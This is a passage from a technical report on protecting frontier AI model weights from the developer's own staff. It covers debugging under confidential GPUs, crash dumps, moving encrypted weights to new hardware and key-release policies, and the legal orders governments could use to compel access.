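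Two rounds are enough for a cluster of any size, as long as there are at least as many groups as machines in each group. For a 9,600-GPU job running on 1,200 machines, 50 groups of 24 would work. If the fault appeared only with the real weights, an approved program could run the replay inside the TEEs and report only which group had failed.

The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which is usually the case at ByteDance, and that the fault recurs during the replay, which is less certain.

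### The hardest faults to find

*Silent data corruption* occurs when a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU produced errors intermittently and only with certain number formats. Engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing, outside the training run, to identify the faulty machines. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

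Reading the weights would probably not have helped much. During training, all the machines combine their gradients and apply the same update. Wan and colleagues explain that one corrupted gradient can therefore contaminate the update everywhere. By the time an engineer notices the problem, the weights are wrong on every machine, including the healthy ones. She learns more by running the same calculation on different machines and comparing the results.

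Software can cause equally obscure faults. OpenAI's team described one in a recorded discussion about training GPT-4.5, a model released in 2025. The run kept crashing, once every hundred or thousand steps. According to quotations collected by Lockwood, who writes about large computing systems, the team found such crashes easy to dismiss but made a point of not giving up on them.

OpenAI's team also faced several bugs with seemingly unrelated symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. The right answer got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the discussion. The cause was a fault in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open-source AI library. OpenAI mostly ran custom GPU routines and used PyTorch's versions only for corner cases, but its run reached code that most users never reach. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training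 GPT-4.5* describes the results as silent correctness failures, so the bug could apparently also give wrong answers without crashing the run.

An engineer found the bug by reading the code, and correcting one line fixed all the outstanding problems. Finding the bug required no access to the weights, since PyTorch's code is public. But OpenAI still had to put the corrected line into a program that was handling the weights.

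This was a common need. In the same discussion, a team member said OpenAI was very unlikely ever to launch a run without bugs. A developer can find some bugs earlier by training a smaller, less sensitive model with full debugging access, and OpenAI did several large trial runs before GPT-4.5. But Wan and colleagues warn that some errors don't appear in small-scale tests.

### Anthropic's experience with restricted data

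Restricting what engineers can see can make debugging harder. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its privacy controls had made the bugs harder to investigate. It explained that the controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

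Anthropic didn't estimate how much delay this caused, and it was only one of several obstacles. The company's quality tests had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. And the three bugs overlapped, producing different symptoms on different hardware.

The case applies only partly to weights. Engineers needed the conversations because a bug might affect one request and not the next, and they couldn't guess which requests had gone wrong. Every request to a given model uses the same weights, and an engineer can send the model any test question and study the answer without reading them. Restricting access to the weights would therefore remove much less of the evidence.

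InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) traces the issues to three bugs outside the weights: a mistake in routing requests, a wrong setting on some servers, and a fault in the compiler that turns code into instructions for Google's AI chips. Anthropic published a short piece of code that demonstrates the compiler fault, so outsiders could study the fault without Claude's weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product, rather than a problem with the weights, led users to complain about the coding tool Claude Code that year.

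All of these faults occurred in finished models, whose weights no longer change. During training, a bug can damage the weights themselves, so engineers have more reason to inspect them. Anthropic's response to the 2025 bugs may still be a useful precedent. The company promised more sensitive quality tests and better tools for investigating users' complaints while protecting their privacy. A developer that can't read its weights would likewise have to build better diagnostic tools in advance.

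### What confidential GPUs switch off

Hardware that hides weights from the machine's owner also hides them from the engineers who maintain the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how two recent generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs restrict access in confidential mode, in which the GPU becomes part of a TEE. The GPU disables JTAG, a hardware port that engineers use to examine a chip from outside. Technicians can normally control the whole machine through a small management computer built into most servers, but in this mode the GPU lets that computer read only basic information about the card's health.

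Confidential mode also switches off the *performance counters*, which record how the parts of the GPU are being used. Engineers rely on these counters to make programs faster. They don't show what is in memory, but an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. ByteRobust also monitors how busy the GPU's main arithmetic units are to detect hung jobs, and would probably lose that signal in confidential mode. It could still detect a hang from the time each training step takes.

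NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns that confidential mode also blocks tools such as Nsight Systems, which shows where a program spends its time. It advises against using the GPU's built-in event timings because they become inaccurate in this mode.

NVIDIA offers engineers a development mode, CC-DevTools, in which the counters work. The GPU still encrypts its traffic as it does in full confidential mode, so a program behaves in much the same way. NVIDIA (2025) states in the August release notes for its Trusted Computing Solutions that GPUs started in this mode are clearly identifiable and fail attestation. A key management system that checks attestation would therefore not send them the data key.

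The key management system has to do the check, because the GPU enforces less in development mode. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver accepts no work until someone has marked the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. In development mode, the GPU is marked as ready from the start and will run whatever it receives, including any readable weights an engineer could load without going through the key management system.

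Under these rules, engineers can measure and tune a program in development mode with made-up weights, then run the same program in full confidential mode with the real ones. A dense model's speed depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on the values of its weights, so the measurements should carry over well. They are less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model, because its weights determine which parts of it are used most.

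NVIDIA's confidential software is changing quickly. According to the August 2025 notes, each protected virtual machine could use only one of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, far too few for training a large model. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a later product, the Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, list support for several B200s in one virtual machine but no change to the development mode.

### Crash dumps

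When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a *crash dump*, so engineers can work out what happened. A dump from a training machine could contain a large piece of the model. ByteRobust makes this more likely by keeping checkpoints in ordinary memory. If the dump contains the data key, which is only 32 bytes, one machine's dump is enough to expose the whole model.

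The best-known example of this danger turned out to be uncertain. In 2023 a hacking group based in China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens. It read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group might have obtained the key:

- In April 2021 a system that signed logins for consumer accounts crashed and produced a crash dump.
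- Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing bug left it there, and Microsoft's scans failed to notice it.
- Staff followed their normal procedure and moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network.
- The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

Microsoft had no logs showing the theft, and presented a crash dump containing the key as the most probable route. In March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had never found such a crash dump. It still thought that the key had probably left the secure system through an operational error and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the hackers got the key.

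After Storm-0558, Microsoft's engineers, who knew their own systems, considered it plausible that a crash dump had leaked a key, even though they had software to remove keys from dumps and scans to catch any that remained. The incident doesn't prove that such a leak happened.

A no-access design doesn't have to rely on such filters. Only software inside the TEE can write a readable dump, and the developer can configure that software to produce a stack trace and an error code, then erase everything else. If engineers need a fuller analysis, the software can encrypt the dump with a key that only an approved analysis program can use. If the debugging team held the key instead, the dumps would become a new access path, and crashes would regularly produce fresh copies of the weights.

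### Each code change is a new program

Engineers can use an approved diagnostic program to answer many questions about the numbers in memory. If a model produces NaNs, for example, the program can go through the layers in order to find where the first NaN appeared. It then reports only the layer number and a few statistics, such as how large the values were just before the NaN.

Questions that nobody foresaw are hard to answer without interactive tools. With an ordinary debugger, an engineer can check one thing, see the result, and check another a minute later. The draft SL5 standard rules out this kind of interactive coding near the weights, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute has removed remote shells, which let staff type commands into a running machine. Each unforeseen question then requires a new diagnostic program, which someone has to approve.

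Banning debuggers does little by itself to protect the weights. An engineer who wants to copy them can hide an export function in a routine bug fix. If her own team approves the fix, the team has an access path even on a machine with no debugger, no shell and no crash dumps.

Freezing the code before training starts would close this access path, but it would also prevent large efficiency gains during the run. ByteDance began its two large jobs with a simple version of the code and improved it as the jobs ran. By the end, the dense job was using its GPUs 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start, and the mixture-of-experts job 1.58 times. Wan and colleagues explain that settings chosen in small tests often work poorly at full scale, so engineers couldn't have made all these improvements in advance.

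The changes are few enough to review carefully. The dense job had 20 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months, or one every four or five days. The mixture-of-experts job had 31 in a month, about one a day. Some of these restarts changed only the data, which need not alter the program. But the count may leave out changes that engineers held until the next failure and made during that restart.

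Delays matter more than the number of reviews. If each of the 31 changes had stopped the mixture-of-experts job for RAND's recommended 24 hours, the job would have taken two months instead of one. But the run can usually continue on the old code while reviewers examine the new version. OpenAI's run, for instance, could have kept crashing and restarting for one more day while someone checked the corrected line. If a new version is faulty, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier one that already has approval. Waiting is expensive only when no approved version works. It would then cost about $460,000 a day for a job on 9,600 GPUs, at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

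Reviewers can also miss things. Many of ByteDance's changes merge several GPU calculations into one to save time, and such code is hard even for specialists to read. A developer can rely less on reviewers by limiting how much information can leave the TEE. If a program may publish 1,000 4-byte statistics at every step of a million-step run, the whole log comes to 4 gigabytes. A trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so even a program that filled the log with stolen weights would get out less than 1% of the model.

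This limit is worthless if the program can read the data key. The key would fit into eight of those statistics, and anyone who recovered it from the log could decrypt a stored checkpoint. The developer would therefore have to divide the software inside the TEE into two parts:

- A small *gatekeeper* holds the keys, decrypts checkpoints, encrypts everything that leaves the TEE and enforces the limit on statistics. It rarely changes.
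- The *training code* works with the readable weights but never sees a key and can't send anything out except through the gatekeeper. Engineers can change it as often as they need to.

With this division, a malicious change to the training code could leak only what fits in the log, so the developer's own staff could approve urgent fixes within minutes. A change to the gatekeeper could expose the whole model, so it would need slow approval from people outside the developer's control, but such changes would be needed only a few times a year.

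No developer is publicly known to train a frontier model this way, and the separation would be hard to enforce. Training code needs very fast connections between GPUs, and the gatekeeper would have to protect that traffic without slowing it down much. The code also uses the GPU driver, which is large and complicated, and a driver bug might let the code reach the gatekeeper's memory and take the keys. Fixing such a bug means changing the protected software itself, so anyone authorized to approve an urgent fix still has an access path.

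## How can encrypted weights move to new hardware?

Restarting a run or fixing its code usually leaves the weights on the same kind of machine, but the developer eventually has to replace the hardware. If the weights are encrypted so that nobody can read them, the new machines can use them only after the old system sends them a key. Whoever decides which machines qualify for the key could choose one that leaks the weights.

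### Why a key can die with its chip

A protected processor can encrypt files with a key that it computes from a secret built into the chip. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes such a key for SEV-SNP, the TEE technology in AMD's server processors. The key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A chip with newer firmware can still compute the keys for older versions, so files encrypted before an update remain readable. No other chip can compute these keys, so if the processor fails, every file that depends on its key is lost.

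NVIDIA also burns a unique, permanent identity key into each GPU during manufacture, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). The GPU uses this key to prove its identity rather than to encrypt stored files. The GPU and the main processor share temporary keys to protect the data passing between them, but NVIDIA warns that these keys are lost when the GPU's driver shuts down.

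AMD also offers cloud companies a key that isn't tied to one chip. It derives the key from a seed that it keeps for each company, so any of that company's machines could open a file encrypted this way. But because AMD keeps the seed, it might be able to work out the key as well. For weights that have to last, it is safer to keep the long-lived key in several HSMs and use each chip's own key only to prove the chip's identity.

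### How long the weights have to last

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated aim is to be able to make old models available again.

Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to how many it serves. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept it available, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made no similar commitment for later models. Most retired models will therefore exist only as stored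 files.

Anthropic called preservation a small and low-cost step, which is true if staff can decrypt the file. Under a no-access design, the file is useless unless some future machine can obtain the key and run an approved program. If Anthropic lasts another 30 years and replaces its machines every five, the key must remain available through about six changes of hardware. Each new generation will also need software that nobody has written yet, so someone must have the authority to approve it.

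In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the criticism that the promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for others to take over the commitment. Anthropic could give a successor a readable copy if it kept ordinary backups, but under a no-access design it would hand over the encrypted file and control of the key-release policy, which is more complicated.

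Weights also have to move between different kinds of chip within the same year. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Each maker has its own way of proving what a chip is, so a policy written for one maker's chips won't work for the others.

### A migration, step by step

Suppose a developer moves a finished model from old GPU machines to new ones without letting anyone read it.

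| Step | Where readable weights exist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The new machine attests | Old machines' protected memory | The chip makers, whose keys sign the attestation |
| 2. The release policy accepts it | Old machines | Whoever controls the list of accepted hardware |
| 3. An HSM encrypts the data key for the new machine | Old machines | Nobody, if the policy works automatically |
| 4. A program converts the weights | Old machines and the converter's protected memory | Whoever approves the conversion program |
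| 5. Another program tests the result | Old and new machines | Whoever sets the pass mark |
| 6. The developer destroys the old copy | New machines only | Whoever can delete keys and remove machines from the list |

Steps 1 to 3 follow the usual key-release procedure. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes it for a protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on part of a physical one). In this version, the verifier also sends the new machine a random number, which the machine must include in its signed evidence so that nobody can get a key by replaying an old attestation.

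#### Converting the weights

The new machines usually need the weights in a different layout. A trillion 16-bit weights would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a developer might spread them over 32 to leave some room. With 192 gigabytes per GPU, 16 would be enough. The conversion program would then have to join the 32 slices of each large table of weights and cut the table into 16.

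Moving to new hardware may also require changing the number format, because newer chips often run fastest with numbers that use fewer bits. One common method stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, along with a scale shared by a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.254, the scale is 0.254/127, or 0.002. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 62, which stands for 0.124. Nobody can recover the original value from the 62, so the developer should keep the 16-bit file and make each new version from it. Otherwise, rounding errors would build up with each conversion.

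Engineers would normally run such a conversion as a script on any convenient server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component with access to readable weights to be inside the attested boundary, which would include the converter. The converter looks like an ideal place to hide a leak because it reads the whole model and writes it out again. The gatekeeper described for debugging would remove most of this danger, because the converter could send data out only through it. But the gatekeeper also needs a version that runs on the new hardware, and whoever approves that version could approve one that leaks.

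#### Testing the result and destroying the old copy

If only the layout has changed, an approved program can put the slices back together and check that every number is the same. If the number format has changed, the numbers are expected to differ, so the program has to run the model on stored test questions and compare its answers with those from the old hardware. For a retired model, the developer must record the old answers before the last old machine is removed.

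Comparing files isn't enough in either case, because a compiler fault like the one Anthropic had in 2025 can spoil a model's answers even if the weights are correct. A test on the new hardware might catch such a fault, and it needs to report only how far the answers differ.

Wiping the old machines is fairly simple because, as Gu and colleagues explain, a confidential GPU erases its memory before another user can use it. Stored files are harder to deal with because the developer can't prove that nobody kept a copy. The developer can make such copies useless by encrypting the converted file with a new data key and having the HSMs delete the old key, after a delay in case the new file turns out to be faulty. If the old machines ever received the archive's data key, the archive also needs a new key and the HSMs need to delete its old one.

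The developer also has to remove the old machines from the accepted list. Their identity keys can't be changed, so a machine sold second-hand could otherwise still request the decryption key for any model whose policy accepts it.

### Moving a running machine or moving a key

Cloud companies often move a running virtual machine to another computer, for example to repair the original computer. This is called *live migration*. Intel and AMD have both built versions for protected virtual machines.

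In Intel's TDX, a small helper program runs in its own TEE on each of the source and destination computers. The helpers attest to each other, check the destination against a migration policy and exchange temporary keys (Intel, 2025). The old processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with one of these keys. The new processor decrypts it and re-encrypts it with its own memory key. A signed token ensures that the virtual machine never runs on both computers at once.

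Both computers must be switched on throughout the transfer. Intel doesn't support saving a protected machine to storage and loading it later, and an April draft of the next version keeps that restriction (Intel, 2026). The method therefore can't restore a model after a fire or preserve one for ten years.

AMD uses a *migration agent*, which is itself a protected virtual machine. The agent supplies a root key that moves with the virtual machine it manages, so files encrypted under that key stay readable after the move. The virtual machine's security policy, including any ban on debugging, moves with it too. But AMD relies on the agent to choose a trustworthy destination and protect the transfer.

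With either technology, whoever writes the helper or agent could make it send the virtual machine anywhere. Both makers identify this software in the attestation, so a key management system can reject a machine whose helper or agent it doesn't recognise.

Migration also makes the protection harder to get right. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found that messages between a protected machine and AMD's security processor aren't tied to a particular computer. An attacker could exploit this to undermine the integrity of attestation reports, among other things. The paper proposed small changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable computer. Google spent part of 2025 reviewing Intel's version with Intel, as Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues describe in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

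None of this yet works for confidential GPUs. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration when a virtual machine has direct control of a GPU, which is how confidential machines use GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing* confirms that confidential mode supports neither live migration nor snapshots of a running GPU program. The reply explains that a malicious infrastructure owner could move someone's data to their own machine. A training program can still save ordinary checkpoints, because it writes those itself.

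Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* shows the same gap in a commercial service. The service offers live migration only on some machines with SEV, AMD's older technology, and on none with SEV-SNP, TDX or a confidential GPU. Even without confidential mode, live migration would be little use for moving to a new hardware generation. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* excludes moves even between H100 and H200 boards, which are closely related.

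Moving a key avoids these limits, because the weights stay in an encrypted file and the new machine starts from scratch. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists a tested setup in which a key manager from the security company Fortanix releases a model's key to machines with AMD processors and confidential GPUs.

HSMs also need replacing. The new HSM creates a public key and proves that it is a genuine device of an accepted type. The old HSM encrypts the long-lived key with that public key and sends the encrypted key to the new one. In commercial products, a few administrators with smart cards or passwords typically decide which HSMs may exchange keys. They could approve an HSM that exports the key, so the list of approved HSMs needs as much protection as the list of GPU machines.

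| Method | Works for stored weights | Works with confidential GPUs | Who could misdirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's TDX migration | No | No | Whoever writes the helper's policy |
| AMD's migration agent | AMD leaves this to the agent | No | Whoever writes the agent |
| Transfer between HSMs | Yes | Yes, since no GPU takes part | HSM administrators |
| Key release after attestation | Yes | Yes | Whoever controls the accepted list |
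| Decrypting and re-encrypting by hand | Yes | Yes | The staff who do it |

The simplest method, which works with any chip, is for an engineer to manually decrypt the file, convert it and encrypt it for the new system. But she has the whole model in readable form while she works.

A no-access design for models on GPUs doesn't need live migration and can switch it off. AMD's processors won't export a virtual machine that started without a migration agent, and Intel's let the owner mark a virtual machine as unable to migrate. The attestation should show this setting so that the key management system can require it.

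Moving encrypted weights to TPUs is harder because Google Cloud doesn't let customers attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. A developer that wanted to serve its model on rented TPUs would have to run it without the kind of protection that its GPU machines give the weights.

### The accepted-hardware list is an access path

The key management system checks a new machine only by comparing a signed statement about it with a list of approved machines. Anyone who can add entries to the list can therefore obtain the weights by adding a machine that doesn't protect them.

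The machine could be genuine but have firmware with a known flaw. It could also be an ordinary computer that uses an identity key extracted from a real chip to sign a false statement that it is running the approved program in a TEE. The key management system would then send it the data key, and the computer's owner could decrypt the weights.

A genuine, properly working machine can also put the weights at risk if an attacker has it. Gu and colleagues note that data in a confidential GPU's memory is unencrypted and protected by access controls. NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory inside, because the company considers this highly impractical. The attack may be more practical for a government laboratory that has its own machine on the approved list and a year to work on it.

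This complicates the earlier advice to list types of hardware, because such a list admits every machine of those types, no matter who owns it. A safer policy would accept a machine only if its type is approved and its serial number is in a register of the developer's own equipment. Adding a serial number to the register would then be sensitive, even for a routine replacement.

Several organisations may share control of the list. In the container-cluster version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, which covers groups of machines that run packaged programs, the software supplier and the machines' operator register the accepted values. NVIDIA publishes known-good versions of its own firmware and drivers, and runs a service that reports whether its certificates are still valid. It could admit a machine that leaks the weights if it vouched for bad firmware, or lock a developer out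 of working machines if it withdrew certificates or closed the service. A developer that needs a model to last for decades will depend on such services for just as long, unless it arranges a substitute.

Like the Weight Custody Manifest, NVIDIA's design protects the model from other parties but not from its owner. The model provider keeps the keys, according to NVIDIA's *Conclusion*, so a developer that adopted the whole design could still add any machine it liked.

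### A log and a second hardware maker

Apple, which recently extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, has built two defences against bad machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes one, a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware the service uses. The ledger is append-only, so anyone checking it can detect if an earlier entry has changed or disappeared.

For weights, such a log would help only if it were public and the HSMs refused to release a key to any machine that wasn't in it. An administrator who added a leaking machine would then leave permanent evidence. If each entry also had to be public for 14 days before the machine could receive a key, outsiders would have time to ask what the machine was for. But they would see only a serial number and some certificates, so a machine whose identity key someone had stolen would look like all the others.

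Apple also requires two independent hardware makers to vouch for the software on any component that could leak users' data if an attacker compromised it. The machines combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Suppose each maker has a 2% chance of losing control of its signing keys over five years, independently of the other makers. The risk of a false attestation is then 2% if only one maker has to vouch for the software, and 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, if two do.

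Using two makers protects the weights only if both vouch for the same part. If Intel vouches for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, a bad GPU can still leak the model, because it holds the weights in readable form. A separate security chip may be able to check the GPU's identity and firmware, but probably not the circuits inside it. A second maker also adds a way to be locked out. If each maker has a 2% chance of withdrawing its support, the chance of losing a machine's approval is about 4%. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies, so their independence from each other protects better against a technical failure than against the US government.

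In Apple's arrangement, customers' own devices check the servers and refuse to send data to software that Apple hasn't approved. A developer protecting weights would lack this advantage, because an HSM does the checking and the developer usually owns the HSM. Apple also keeps complete control over the approved software. It designed the system to protect users' data, so it had no need to limit its own ability to change the programs that read its models.

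### A fleet replaced after five years

The most drastic remedy is to permanently fix the release policy's list of machines. Suppose a developer launches a model with a trillion weights on 1,000 machines, each with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. One copy of the model needs four machines. The release policy lists these 1,000 machines, and nobody can ever add another.

After five years, newer chips are much cheaper to run, and the developer replaces the fleet. It can't move this model, so it keeps 40 of the old machines and scraps the rest. If a tenth of the remaining machines fail each year, the stock shrinks as follows.

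| Years after launch | Fixed list: old machines left | Extendable list: fleet replacements so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 2 |
| 15 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |

After about 27 years, fewer than four machines on the fixed list would be left, too few to hold the model. Storing the machines would be cheap, but running four of them all year would cost about $560,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

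The HSMs would probably fail first. If the policy also forbids new HSMs, and the existing ones fail at the same rate, each has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. With five, there is a 52% chance that all have failed by then. The developer would need 36 to bring that chance below 1%.

Firmware is a more immediate problem. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* states that a firmware or driver update can change a machine's evidence, and tells operators to update the accepted values before releasing keys again. A fixed policy would then reject the patched machine. If researchers later found a serious flaw, the developer would have to leave it unpatched or lose access to the model. The policy could instead accept any newer firmware signed by the chip maker, but the chip maker could then sign a version that leaks the weights.

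With an extendable list, the developer adds the new machines in year five and goes through the six steps. Sending 2 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes less than three minutes, so approval and testing would take nearly all the time. The model could last indefinitely, but someone would have to extend the list five times in 25 years, not counting repairs and firmware updates. If each extension carried a 2% risk of adding a leaking machine, the total risk would be almost 10%.

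A fixed list suits a model that the developer expects to sell for a few years and then abandon. It wouldn't work for a promise like Anthropic's, which lasts as long as the company does. A developer that made such a promise under a no-access design would need a list that could be extended, but not by its own staff alone. Outsiders would have to approve each new type of machine and each new version of the gatekeeper, with a public log and a waiting period. Fleet replacements are predictable years in advance, so even a wait of several months need not interrupt service.

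## What can a government order a developer to do with these paths?

If a developer keeps an access path for its own use, a government may be able to order the developer to use it. The easiest order to obey is one for a key the developer already keeps in a safe, and the hardest is one to rebuild its systems so that it can read its future models.

| Demand | Restoring a run | Debugging | Moving to new hardware |
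|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a key or copy that already exists | The recovery key for a backup | A readable crash dump, or the key to encrypted dumps | A readable file left over from a conversion |
| Use an existing emergency procedure | A manual override for a stalled restart | Break-glass access to a machine's memory | Decrypting and re-encrypting by hand |
| Approve new software or a new machine | A restart program that also exports the weights | A diagnostic program that also exports them | A government machine on the accepted list |
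| Redesign the system | A recovery key for every future checkpoint | A permanent tool that can read the weights | A readable master copy of every future model |

A key is useless without the encrypted file it decrypts. If a cloud company stores that file, a government could order the company to supply it and the developer to supply the key.

### Handing over a key that already exists

In the clearest recent example, the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in early 2025 in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft gave the FBI the recovery keys for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, its disk encryption software for Windows, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes this as the first known case of Microsoft giving such keys to law enforcement.

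Microsoft had the keys because Windows uploads them to the company's cloud by default, so that people who get locked out can recover their files. Microsoft receives about 20 requests for keys a year. HotHardware reports that in many cases it can't help because the user never stored a key with it. Microsoft was equally willing to obey a valid order in all these cases, but it could do so only when it had a copy of the key. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* likewise concludes that BitLocker's protection depends heavily on where the recovery key is stored.

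*Microsoft gave FBI a set of BitLocker encryption keys*, a repost of a news report, states that the FBI asked for the warrant six months after seizing the laptops. Microsoft still had the keys, so the delay made no difference. A developer that destroys the keys to old checkpoints on a fixed schedule would have fewer to hand over. It would have to adopt the schedule before any order arrived, since destroying a key afterwards would probably be a crime.

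The case is weaker evidence about how an AI developer would respond. The laptops weren't Microsoft's, and the company lost little by complying. A developer would be giving up its most valuable property, so it would have much more reason to fight the order in court. The FBI also wanted evidence of a particular crime and already had the disks that held it. Weights would seldom be evidence of that kind, so a government would probably need a different legal basis. The case does show that a company with a spare key can't claim that encryption prevents it from complying.

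In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026), a reader posting as Vesselin Bontchev blamed Microsoft for storing the recovery keys unencrypted. Microsoft could have made them unreadable to itself by encrypting each one with a key held in the laptop's security chip. But the recovery key would then have been useless if the chip broke, which is one of the times a user needs it. Keeping a long-lived key in several HSMs avoids this problem.

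### A US rule for companies that don't hold the key

One US law already treats companies differently depending on whether they hold a key. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), from 1994, requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that investigators with legal authority can tap them. Its encryption clause, 47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(3), requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's communication, or ensure that the government can, only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

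Under CALEA, a phone company that sells encrypted calls and keeps the keys has to decrypt a call when investigators have the authority to listen. If only the callers' phones hold the keys, the company doesn't have to decrypt the call or change the service.

AI developers probably can't rely on this clause. CALEA binds telecommunications carriers, and its definitions (also on govinfo) exclude companies insofar as they provide information services. A court would probably put an AI model in that category. Also, the clause covers communications that a customer has encrypted, whereas weights are the developer's own files. And it limits only the duties that CALEA creates, so the government could still use another law.

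Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers, but it would have to decide what it means to "possess" a key. A developer whose key exists only inside an HSM might argue that it doesn't have the information needed to decrypt anything. The government could reply that the developer owns the HSM and decides which programs get the key. The developer's argument would be much stronger if it couldn't change the release policy on its own.

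### Using an emergency procedure

A government can use a company's break-glass procedure without ordering it to build anything new. If an engineer can inspect a machine's memory with two managers' consent, a government can order the managers to consent and the engineer to copy what she finds. Quorum custody works the same way, except that the order must cover enough holders to meet the threshold. The company would struggle to argue that the task was unreasonable, because its staff already do it for their own purposes.

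A secret order is easier to hide if it relies on a procedure that staff use often. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs by hand about 100 times a day to change code or data. If each restart had given someone access to readable weights, an extra one done for a government would have been hard to notice in the log.

If the government orders a developer to use a procedure, it can get only what that procedure produces. An emergency tool that releases a stack trace and an error code would not give it the weights. To get those, the government would have to make the developer approve a different tool.

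### Signing new software or accepting a new machine

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI couldn't use its own. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other work.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that courts were sceptical because this law gave the government no substantive power to compel production. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the government wanted. In the best-known case, the FBI dropped its request after finding another way into a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. No appeals court settled the question.

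A developer with signing authority would be in a position similar to Apple's. The government could order it to approve a version of its training program that writes readable weights to a disk. This would probably take less work than Apple's task, because the program already has the weights in memory and can save a checkpoint.

A developer could comply with an order to accept a new machine by adding a serial number to a list, as it does whenever it replaces a broken server. This requires no programming, so the developer would struggle to argue, as Apple could, that the government was making it create something new. Hardware migration may therefore leave a developer with a weaker legal defence than debugging does, even though debugging seems to bring people closer to the weights.

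A government could also order a chip maker to sign a false attestation, and the developer might never find out. This option is most realistic for the United States, where NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are based.

### Ordering a redesign

In the United Kingdom, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows this last kind of demand. The Home Secretary can give a company a *technical capability notice*, which requires it to be able to provide certain kinds of help. Apple has been fighting the use of this power since early 2025.

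The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a valid warrant. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK had given Apple a notice, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users the same month. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the withdrawal apparently satisfied the notice. If so, Apple could comply by withdrawing a feature that kept it from reading users' data, without building a new way into anyone's data.

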